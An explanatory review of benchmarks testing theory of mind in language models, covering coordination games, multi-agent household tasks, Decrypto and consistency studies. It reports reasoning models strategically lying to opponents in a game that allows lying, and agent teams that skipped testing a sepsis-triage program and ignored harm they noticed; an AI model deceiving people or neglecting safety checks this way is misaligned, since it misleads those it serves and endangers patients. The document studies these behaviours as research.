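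Written reasoning made a large difference. In the story about the apple, GPT-5 chose to pass when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it worked out that the players still in the room could have moved the apple, and asked B. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for nine models that can process images. The models had to take account of what another person could and couldn't see. Without written reasoning, they answered from their own viewpoint on 78% of trials, and reasoning corrected this in several of them.

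Ackerman also made the stories harder. Adding events that didn't affect what anyone knew made little difference to models that answered at once. He then added changes in what people knew or believed. For example, someone would move an object while B was out, making B's belief false, and then move it back. These changes lowered accuracy on the tasks about other players even when the number of events stayed the same. We would expect this if the models were tracking beliefs, although moving an object back and forth also makes the plain facts harder to follow. Reasoning models were also sensitive to the irrelevant events, because the extra text sometimes confused their reasoning.

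### Lying to win

Ackerman's game allows players to lie. Suppose C knows that the bag holds an apple and will have to say so. If the model passes, the opponents get a point. If the model spends half a point to tell C that the bag holds a brick, and C believes it, the opponents don't get the point. A lie is worth half a point only when C would otherwise be right, so the model has to know what C believes to lie well.

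When GPT-5's chat version had to act immediately in this situation, it chose to pass. When it could reason first, it worked out that C had seen the apple go in, and told C that the bag held a brick. Reasoning models lied more often, and they were much better at limiting their lies to opponents who would otherwise have answered correctly. Models without written reasoning rarely managed this.

These lies show that the model can work out which false statement would change someone's behaviour, and when lying would be pointless. They don't show that it would deceive the people it works for, because it was playing a competitive game whose rules allow lying. But a better theory-of-mind score isn't evidence of good intentions either, since the inference that lets an assistant see that Ruth still expects to present at three would also let a rival's assistant see that it only has to confirm her mistake.

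The newest models in the study, from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that their developers may have trained them to be more honest. If so, they may still be able to lie but be less inclined to, and counting lies in a game can't distinguish a lack of inclination from a lack of ability.

### Choosing the same word as a stranger

In Ackerman's game, the model can tell someone what they don't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removes that option in a game from Google called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. The game takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't communicate make the same choice by looking for one that stands out to everyone.

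Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word. In one of the ten scenarios, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. The best choice depends on who knows whose profession, which the instructions always tell both players.

| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
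|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | *Stitches*, which suits both |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | *Scalpel* |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | *Bicycle*, which has nothing to do with either |

In the asymmetric condition, which is the most interesting one, the surgeon can't look for a word that suits both players because she doesn't know who the other player is. She does know that the other player has been told about her, so *scalpel* is a reasonable choice. The tailor has to see the situation from her side and give up both his own word and the shared word that would have been right if she had known about him.

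Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Each model played 90 games, covering the ten scenarios in all three conditions with three prompts: one asked for the word alone, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to consider what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly 100% of the time in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions. Most other models chose it only about 20–30% of the time in the asymmetric condition, usually failing because the tailor chose *fabric* or *stitches*. In the zero-knowledge condition, most models almost never succeeded unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and even then they succeeded only 10–30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled there without that prompt. Players tended to choose the word for their own profession, as though the other player could see what that profession was.

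The paper reports no chance level, but two players who pick at random would choose the same word 25% of the time and both choose the *expected* word about 6% of the time. A score of 20–30% on the expected word is therefore better than random guessing but still poor.

The expected word may not always be the best one. A pair of players who picked *bicycle* every time, because it is the odd one out, would win all 90 games without considering anyone's knowledge. Rocca and colleagues would count only the pair's zero-knowledge games as proper successes. This protects the test from a shortcut, but a model can also win a game and get no credit. There were no human players for comparison, so it isn't known which words people would choose.

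The test also has only ten scenarios, which is very few. Each combination of condition and prompt has ten games, so a score of 20% means two wins, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Two of the scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use nearly the same words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, since the word that counted as shared was based on its own associations.

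Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only judge of the models' written reasoning. Its judgments affect the explanation of the failures, though not the wins, because a program can check whether two words match. Rocca and colleagues attribute the failures largely to errors about who knows what. They also report that some players tracked everyone's knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate, which would be another case of literal theory of mind without the functional kind. Humans need to check that finding before anyone relies on it.

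### Comparing the games

The four tests differ mainly in where they look for a break between a belief and an action.

| Test | What it separates | Score without any insight | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with a fixed partner | Predicting a move from responding to it | Regret of 1 point a round | A simple learning program |
| SimpleToM | Recognising ignorance from predicting and judging what it leads to | 50% on each question | People, who answer the three questions more consistently |
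| Ask, tell or pass | Knowledge of one's own ignorance from knowledge of other people's | 50% on each task | Ten people recruited through AI alignment chat groups |
| Choosing the same word | Private knowledge from shared knowledge | 25% for any match, 6% for the expected word | None |

Chance levels change what a score means. GPT-4o's 49.5% on SimpleToM's behaviour question looks like guessing, while its 15.3% on the judgment question is so far below 50% that it must be making the same mistake repeatedly. A repeated mistake may have a simple remedy, such as the reminder that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50% at recognising its own ignorance, but choosing to pass every time would earn the same score, so the 50% doesn't show partial ability.

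Human players help to show whether the scenarios are fair, as they did with Ullman's altered stories. Ackerman's ten players showed that careful people can understand the game and find the intended moves. He admits that they were probably more attentive than average, so we can't tell from their results how a typical person would do.

Anyone who cites an early failure should give the date and the model's name. Llama-2 70B's failure to play paper still shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee good action, but it isn't evidence of what a current model will do, since a small reasoning model had already solved the same game by 2025. Ackerman's results with and without written reasoning show that a model's settings matter too. An office that wants to know whether its assistant notices when it doesn't know something should test that assistant with the asking game, using its usual settings and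 scenarios in which the calendar may have changed since the assistant last looked.

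## Longer tasks with partners and private information

Most of the games described so far end after a move or two, and the other players do little except know or not know something. Office work is messier. Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant too. Tom's assistant knows that the client meeting is now at ten, and Ruth's assistant knows that her train arrives at half past ten. Each assistant has to realise what the other doesn't know and pass it on in time, while doing its other jobs. Several recent tests put language models in situations like this. These tests are closer to real use than a question about Sally's marble, but a team can fail a long task for many reasons, and only some involve theory of mind.

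### How EnactToM builds a task

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks set in simulated homes. A few agents, usually three, have to put objects in the right places and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, isn't allowed to enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, some agents can't message each other directly, so a third agent has to pass information between them.

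In one task, the team has to put away a picture frame:

- Agent A knows that the frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but may not enter the kitchen.
- Agent B knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet, but may not enter the closet.
- Agent C can enter both rooms but knows neither fact.

The formal goal of each task combines physical conditions with an operator K, for "knows that":

K_A(φ) means that A knows fact φ

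K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows φ

An agent counts as knowing a fact if it has seen it or someone has told it. The K operators go up to three deep. New tasks come from an automated process:

1. A coding agent writes the formal goal, then a description for the whole team and the private facts for each agent. The private facts can include which cabinet is the right one, but not whom to tell.
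2. A program checks that the goal is well formed and nested to the required depth. A planner that knows everything checks that some sequence of actions and messages achieves it.
3. Two language models rate the task on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is needed. Both have to approve it.
4. In a control run, every agent gets all the private information. If the agents still fail, the process rejects the task.

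The control run screens out tasks that are hard because of navigation or handling objects. When Juneja and colleagues left it out, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information, so it seems necessary. Without the ban on coordination advice, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow instructions instead of working out what their partners needed.

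As with questions about nested beliefs, a task's stated depth can overstate the reasoning required. In one example, agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows that a bowl is on a table. The planner uses one message to tell agent 0 about the bowl and another to tell it that agent 1 knows. A person who hears "I've put the bowl on the table" learns both at once. When Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand, they judged the stated depth valid in 49, but in 16 of those a single direct message was enough.

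A run succeeds if the objects and furniture end up in the right state. The K conditions don't affect this score. They become questions that the agents answer after the run, such as what another agent would say about whether a cabinet is open. Each run therefore gives one score for functional theory of mind (acting well) and another for literal theory of mind (answering correctly).

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

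Each model attempted each task three times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k runs, and Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If every run of every task had the same independent chance p of success, then:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k = p^k

With p = 40% and k = 3, Pass@3 would be 78% and Pass^3 would be 6%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings the two figures closer together. Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of its runs on the easier EnactToM tasks. The formulas would give a Pass@3 of 81% and a Pass^3 of 8%, but the actual figures were 70% and 22.5% because the model could solve some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

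Pass@k suits work that someone can easily check and repeat, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Pass^k is more relevant to Ruth, who can't repeat Thursday's meeting if the assistants fail.

### What the zero means

On the hard set, all seven models had a Pass^3 of 0%, though they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Pass^3 measures acting more strictly than this average measures answering. The table uses the average over single runs for both acting and answering.

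| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
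| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

There is still a large gap on the hard tasks, but almost none on the standard tasks. Four of the seven models did better at acting than at answering, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. So EnactToM doesn't show that models can generally state beliefs better than they can use them.

The gap on the hard tasks also has two sources, because acting got worse and answering improved from 19% to 45%. A harder task shouldn't make it easier to say what a partner knows, so the belief questions in the two sets probably differ in difficulty. DeepSeek-v3.2's jump from 0% to 36.7% is especially odd. The runs for DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were incomplete, and missing runs counted as failures.

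The results appear to cover only 40 tasks per set, though Juneja and colleagues describe 150. Every overall Pass@3 and Pass^3 is a multiple of 2.5%, which is one task in 40, and the margins of error also fit 120 runs, or 40 tasks attempted three times. A model that could reliably solve a few percent of such tasks might easily solve none of 40. The best average on the hard tasks was 8.3%, by DeepSeek-v3.2. When averages are this low, a Pass^3 of zero adds little information. If DeepSeek-v3.2 had the same chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 1,700.

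The low scores don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because the tasks, like ExploreToM's stories, were selected partly because models failed them. The coding agent worked from example tasks, most of which GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed (90% for the hard set and 80% for the standard set). A new task was also normally included only if a target model failed it with private information but solved it in the control run.

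This way of choosing tasks also weakens the control. If the process compares one run of each kind, a task that the model solves half the time under both conditions has a 25% chance of being selected by luck. And the control shows only that some model could handle the physical side of a task, not that all seven could. Full-information scores for each model would show whether they could, but the published results don't include them.

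Another problem is that the belief questions come after the run. An agent may realise that its partner didn't know the right cabinet only when it sees the frame on the wrong one, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent knew this in time to send a message. To find out, a tester would have to pause a copy of the run before the decision and ask then.

The newest models in the table are from the GPT-5.4 generation, so the results may not hold for those of late 2026.

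### Thirty-seven breakdowns

In the picture-frame task, agent A spent the first 15 turns looking for objects and doing other chores. Agent B didn't know the right cabinet, so it guessed and sent agent C to cabinet 40. By the time A mentioned cabinet 43, C had put the frame in the wrong place and used up its messages.

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and classed 37 of them as breakdowns in tracking or sharing knowledge. In seven, an agent kept a decisive fact to itself until too late. In eight, an agent acted without making sure the teammate who needed to know about the action had heard. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages, for example by writing to someone it couldn't reach. Other agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter, or mishandled private goals.

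These descriptions are more useful than the score because a developer can learn from them what to look for. But they don't establish that poor theory of mind caused the failures. Agent A may not have considered what B didn't know, or it may have known that B lacked the information and still put its own chores first.

Some of the examples are doubtful even as descriptions of the failure. In one, an agent opens a fridge and never tells the others. Only physical conditions count towards success, and the fridge was open, so the agent's silence can't by itself have made the team fail. A late message says that a bottle was still missing. In another example, the team has to leave a fridge open, but one agent has a private goal of closing it, announces the goal and closes the fridge. Juneja and colleagues call this sabotage and say that the agent failed to consider how its teammates would react,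 but the agent was also following its private instructions.

### Hints for a partner and an eavesdropper

In the board game Decrypto, a player has to be clear to a partner and obscure to an opponent at the same time. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted it for language models. Alice and Bob share four numbered words, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn goes like this:

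1. Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and the eavesdropper, Eve, guess the code separately. Eve doesn't know the four words.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses.

Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. This gets harder as Eve collects hints. For example, the hints "lightning" and "Zeus" for the same digit suggest that its word is related to storms.

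A good Bob reasons about what Alice thinks Eve will think. In simplified form, Lupu and colleagues write his best estimate as:

P_Bob(code given hints) is proportional to P_literal(code given hints)^a × (1 − P_Eve(code given hints))^b

The first factor is high for codes that fit the plain meaning of the hints, and the second is high for codes that Eve is unlikely to guess. The exponents a and b represent how much Alice cares about helping Bob and hiding the code from Eve, respectively. If two codes fit the hints equally well, Bob should choose the one that Eve would be less likely to guess, because Alice would have avoided hints that gave the code away.

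To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two humans, as Alice and Bob, played against a Llama model as Eve. They kept Alice's hints and Eve's guesses but replaced the human Bob with a model. The human pairs won 40% of their games, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17%, DeepSeek-R1 7% and GPT-4o 3%. Ten games is a very small sample, but only Bob changed, so a model's poor result can't be due to poor hints from Alice.

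Two simple programs that match words by statistical similarity won none of these games. Yet when such programs played with each other, they beat every language-model pair tested. They shared a strategy and made similar word associations, so they didn't need to work out what a stranger would understand. Two copies of the same assistant could likewise work well together but confuse Ruth.

Training on theory-of-mind stories didn't help either. The Llama model that Sclar and colleagues had trained on ExploreToM lasted 2.5 turns as Bob, compared with 3.0 for the version without that training.

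Lupu and colleagues also asked Alice to predict Eve's guess. All the models shown except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would find the code on nearly every turn, but she found it on only about 52%. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't set aside their own knowledge of the secret words.

That criticism may be right, but the test doesn't fully show it. If Eve is right about half the time, the real code is usually her single most likely guess, so if Alice has to name one code, she should often name that one. It would be fairer to ask Alice *how likely* Eve is to be right. On the first turn, for example, Eve has to choose among 24 codes with no earlier hints, so the answer should be about 4%. The models' written answers do support the criticism, since only Llama pointed out that Eve could do no better than guess at random on that turn.

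Another experiment first asked Eve to guess the four words. Separate prompts then showed her the real words and asked either what she had thought before or what a second eavesdropper would think. Most models avoided attributing the real words to someone who couldn't have known them. None scored above 10% when the answer had to match Eve's original guess. But a second eavesdropper could reasonably make a different wrong guess, so failing this stricter test isn't clearly a failure of theory of mind.

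The lay summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. That comparison is too strong given these doubts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Arranging what someone will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the usual test. Instead of asking what a character believes, it gives the model a belief to bring about by moving people and objects. One goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution has three steps:

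1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

The study used 600 tasks, some of which combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs. Forty people did the same tasks by dragging pictures around a screen, after passing two practice tasks. On the 440 tasks that required a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%. People succeeded about 55% of the time, judging by the reported variance. GPT-5 was the only model to beat them, though its results varied more between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception.

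The table below pairs each false-belief task with its question version, which a model passed only by answering every question correctly.

| Model | Passed both versions | Passed only the questions | Passed only by acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |

GPT-5 failed 102 tasks when they were posed as questions, but solved 74 of them (73%) by acting. It solved 82% of the tasks it passed as questions, so its answers were a poor guide to which tasks it could carry out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31% of the tasks it failed as questions and 52% of those it passed, so its answers were a better guide.

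GPT-5 scored 80% on the belief-arranging test, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on EnactToM's standard tasks. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, including how their makers chose the tasks. But one difference seems important. In the belief-arranging test, the model could see everything and the characters went wherever it sent them, whereas Tom's assistant can't send Ruth to another room to correct her beliefs. Planning what someone will see may be easier for these models than working with partners who have their own information and make their own moves.

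### Other reasons for a team to fail

Agents can understand each other well and still leave a job undone because each treats it as someone else's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

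With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The same model's gap was only 3 points on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A single agent's safety score is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team will perform.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 3.9 points. This is a statistical association, and something else might have made a run both more careful and safer.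 On the news job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Letting the agents chat in a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety and letting it change any file worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked best. Appointing the agent didn't in itself give it any new information about what its colleagues knew, so the improvement suggests that the agents had lacked a duty or permission to act more than an understanding of one another.

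The two explanations can overlap, though. An agent that skips a test because it wrongly expects a colleague to run it has misjudged the colleague's intentions. Asking each agent who will test the program, before it finishes its own part, would show whether it had made this mistake. It would also help to ask agent A, which did its chores while nobody told C about cabinet 43, who it expected to tell C.

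Communication can also fail in ways that have little to do with understanding others. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three of them:

- **The format loses information.** One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and the two reports together reveal nothing. Naming the connectors would settle it.
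- **The sender leaves out the relevant fact.** One agent has an error code and another has the manual. With a tight message limit, a Qwen model got 74 of 100 cases right when the manual's holder had to write first, and all 100 when it heard the code first. A small Gemma model forgot to send the code in 32 of 50 cases.
- **The receiver misuses what it gets.** With a manual of 1,024 entries, the Qwen model received every entry but got only 22 of 25 cases right. With a larger reasoning budget, it got all 25.

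A joint result can't show which agent failed, since the partner may also be at fault. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had one agent guide or mislead another through speech, gaze and movement. Most of the small open models they tested gave no coherent signals, and even when there were signals to follow, the partner often failed to use them.

Good teamwork doesn't prove theory of mind either. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 1,000 household tasks and varied what the agents knew about each other. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort, and sharing the locations of objects cut the time taken by up to 25%. But requiring an agent to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, even though the agents mentioned their partners much more often.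 Their teamwork seems to have come from reacting to what they could see. The models were mostly smaller or cheaper ones, and stronger models might make better use of a prediction.

### Controls that separate the causes

In EnactToM's control run, every agent has all the private facts, so no agent has to work out what its partners lack or pass anything on. This separates those two tasks from navigation, but not from each other. A list of who knows what, like the one Ackerman gave players in the asking game, would separate them. Each agent would learn what its partners know and which rooms they can enter, but the facts themselves would stay private, so it would still have to pass them on.

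| Suspected cause | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Navigation or other practical skills | Gives every agent all the private facts. If the team still fails, the cause is probably practical. |
| Not working out who knows what | Gives every agent a list of what its partners know and can do, without the private facts themselves |
| Too few messages, or a format that loses information | Raises the message limit, or has agents send the facts instead of their conclusions |
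| A relevant fact that nobody sends | Reads the messages, then delivers the missing fact at the right moment |
| Misuse of facts that arrive | Gives the agent that decides all the facts directly, and then a larger reasoning budget |
| Nobody taking responsibility | Names one agent to check the result, without giving it new facts |
| A weak partner | Replaces the partner with a person or a fixed program, as in the replayed Decrypto games |

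Tom could have someone test his assistant and Ruth's on 100 simulated weeks of moved meetings. Suppose they get everyone to the right place in 70 of them (all the numbers are invented). With all the private facts, they succeed in 97, so they can handle the calendar. With only a list of who knows what, they succeed in 92. Most of the failures then come from not working out what the other assistant or its user doesn't know, and a reliable record of who has heard what should help. If instead the list raised the score only to 72, but making Tom's assistant responsible for confirming every change raised it to 93, Tom could fix most of the problem by adding one line to the instructions.

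## Looking behind the score: consistency, strategy and internal representations

Two models can get the same score by different methods, and the method affects which one will handle a new kind of case. Researchers have tried to identify the method by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, inferring a strategy from a long series of its choices, or examining the computation inside it. All three approaches test more than whether a model's behaviour matches a person's, but none requires the model to compute as a person does.

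### Do the answers come from one theory?

If a model has a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, its answers to different questions should all follow from that theory. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, turn this idea into three criteria:

- **Coherence:** the model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically when it predicts an action.
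- **Abstractness:** its predictions stay the same when the setting changes but the structure doesn't.
- **Consistency:** what it infers from an action about someone's mind agrees with what it predicts from that mind about the action.

One study tested GPT-4o in two imaginary worlds. In one, a man named Jason chooses between two containers of fruit. In the other, a visitor to a foreign film festival chooses between two screenings.

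| | Fruit world | Film world |
|---|---|---|
| Near option | A closed box beside him | A film starting in 5 minutes |
| Far option | A covered basket about 50 steps away | A film starting in 90 minutes |
| Possible contents | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |
| He likes only apples (or action), and thinks the near option has only oranges (or romance) and the far one only apples (or action) | He walks to the basket | He waits for the later film |

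The prompt states what the man likes, what he believes about each option, and what the options really contain, which he can't see. Muchovej and colleagues tried all 243 combinations and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each choice. They compared these predictions with a rule that weighs beliefs, desires and costs, and with simpler rules that leave out some of these. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full rule best in both worlds, though less closely in the film world. The fruit world is a fairly easy test of coherence, because the full rule predicts that Jason will choose the nearby box 85% of the time. But GPT-4o also predicted the basket in some of the cases where the full rule did, so it wasn't just choosing the shorter walk.

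Muchovej and colleagues tested abstractness by correlating GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers to the matching questions in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of answers in both worlds.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
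| The desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

These correlations are low for a model that is supposed to apply one theory to both worlds, but the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit, while someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance film. A visitor who dislikes romance might therefore sensibly wait 85 minutes longer for a pure action film, but Jason would have no reason to walk past the mixed box. This difference affects desires most, because we can infer from the wait that the visitor dislikes romance. It may explain part of the 0.18. Muchovej and colleagues also report no answers from people, who might not reach a correlation of 1 either.

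The test of consistency runs backwards, from actions to mental states. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. GPT-4o gives a 90% probability that he walks to the basket if he likes only apples, 10% if he likes both fruits, and 5% if he likes only oranges (these numbers are invented). He walks to the basket. If the three tastes were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

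P(likes only apples) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 86%

A model with a single theory should give about the same figure when asked directly what Jason likes. Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient test, in which they put the tastes and beliefs GPT-4o had inferred back into the original question and checked whether it now predicted Jason's action. GPT-4o didn't reach full agreement on either test, and it fell well short on the strict one. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is too strong, because imperfect agreement doesn't rule out a relation.

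In November 2024, they queried the version of GPT-4o released that May. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but they tested only this one and had it answer without reasoning first, so the result doesn't show how later models behave.

The method is still useful because testers can apply it without seeing inside the model or assuming that a good theory of mind must resemble ours. A tester could ask Tom's assistant what Ruth will do if she thinks the meeting is at three, then describe her doing it and ask what time she thinks the meeting is. The tester could then repeat both questions about a contract draft she hasn't read. If the answers disagree, the assistant's success with meetings is weak evidence of how it will handle contracts.

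### Inferring a strategy from choices

Sohail and colleagues try to infer a model's method from how it plays. They collected data from 2,099 language model runs and 251 people in two repeated games, played against programs whose depth of reasoning the researchers had set.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off if not. The employer is a program that learns from the employee's choices and also considers what the employee expects of it. Sohail and colleagues compared three ways of learning to play against it:

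- **Reward learning** repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer's reasons.
- **First-order play** estimates from past rounds how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, and responds to that.
- **Second-order play** also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own last choice.

If P is the estimated probability of no inspection, the two deeper strategies update it after each round like this:

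first-order: new P = P + η(e − P)

second-order: new P = P + η(e − P) + κ(w − q)

Here e is 1 if the employer skipped the inspection and 0 if not, w is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, and q is the employer's presumed estimate of the chance that the employee would work. The constants η and κ set how quickly the player learns.

Suppose P is 50%, q is 20%, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.25. The employee works and the employer inspects. A first-order player lowers P to 35%, expects another inspection, and works again. A second-order player also adds 0.25 × 0.8 to that 35%, because the employer didn't expect the employee to work and may now relax. This brings P to 55%, so the second-order player shirks. The two players choose differently after the same round, so a long record of choices can distinguish their strategies.

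Sohail and colleagues fitted each strategy to the choices and estimated how well it would predict choices left out of the fitting, so that a flexible strategy would not score better by fitting noise. They also included a player who works at a fixed rate and never learns. In one condition, they prompted a model to predict the employer's choice first.

| Player | Average payoff | Average payoff when told to predict first | Best-fitting strategy |
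|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Second-order |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Second-order |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Reward learning, then second-order with the prompt |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | Reward learning, then first-order with the prompt |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Fixed rate, then second-order with the prompt |

The prompt raised Gemini's earnings by more than half, yet its predictions were right less often than chance. The published payoffs are consistent with a rule that pays 50 for the right choice and nothing for the wrong one, so random choices would average 25. Under that rule, Gemini chose correctly in about 28% of rounds without the prompt and about 45% with it, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The employer could probably exploit Gemini easily without the prompt and less easily with it. The gain doesn't show that Gemini had learned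 to predict the employer's choices, even though a second-order strategy fits Gemini's own choices best.

The best-fitting strategy can also fit badly. Sohail and colleagues simulated players who followed each best-fitting strategy and compared them with the real players. For people, the simulation reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and what they earned. Reward learning was the best fit for DeepSeek without the prompt, but the simulated players worked in 66% of rounds and the real DeepSeek worked in 1%. For GPT-5, the simulation reproduced what it earned and how often it worked, but not how often it switched.

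GPT-5 only matched people in the inspection game, but in rock-paper-scissors it outscored them against each of three programs. The simplest program relied on its own past moves. The second expected the player to do the same and countered that, and the third expected the player to reason like the second and countered that. To win, a player has to think one step further than the opponent. GPT-5's score rose as the opponents got more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. When Sohail and colleagues estimated the depth of reasoning behind each move, GPT-5 was most often exactly one step ahead of each opponent, but people were clearly one step ahead only of the simplest.

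The evidence that GPT-5 adapted is stronger than the evidence of how it adapted. Nearly half the rounds gave no clear estimate of reasoning depth, and players who more often reasoned at the right depth didn't earn significantly more. The conditions also favoured GPT-5, which saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and no list. Each GPT-5 run faced only one opponent, so it never had to detect that a new opponent reasoned differently.

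### Why the two studies can both be right

Muchovej and colleagues deny that GPT-4o has a theory of mind, while Sohail and colleagues report clear signs of mentalizing in several models. The two studies share no model, task or criterion, so they don't contradict each other.

The models differ in age and in how they answered. Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's immediate answer, while GPT-5 reasoned before each move. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning helped with altered false-belief stories, so it might also help with the fruit and film tasks.

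The tasks also require different abilities. In the fruit world, a model gets a description of someone's beliefs and tastes and has no chance to learn from mistakes. In a repeated game, it gets feedback every round, and only the opponent's next move matters. A short program containing the second-order formula could play the inspection game well but couldn't answer questions about the fruit world. A model that answers questions about Jason with perfect consistency could still be too slow to notice that an employer has changed tactics.

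Finally, a strategy can pass Sohail and colleagues' comparison by describing one game better than rival strategies do. The comparison doesn't test whether the model uses the same theory elsewhere, as Muchovej and colleagues require. Researchers could test newer models for this in both of Muchovej and colleagues' worlds, after replacing the action-romance films with something a visitor can enjoy in part, such as a double bill he may leave early.

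### Information that is present but not used

With both of these methods, researchers infer the computation from the answers. With an open model, they can also examine the computation directly. Keller and Eisenmann explain that this is hard, even though every step is known, because the training process sets billions of parameters automatically and nobody can tell what a given parameter is for by looking at it.

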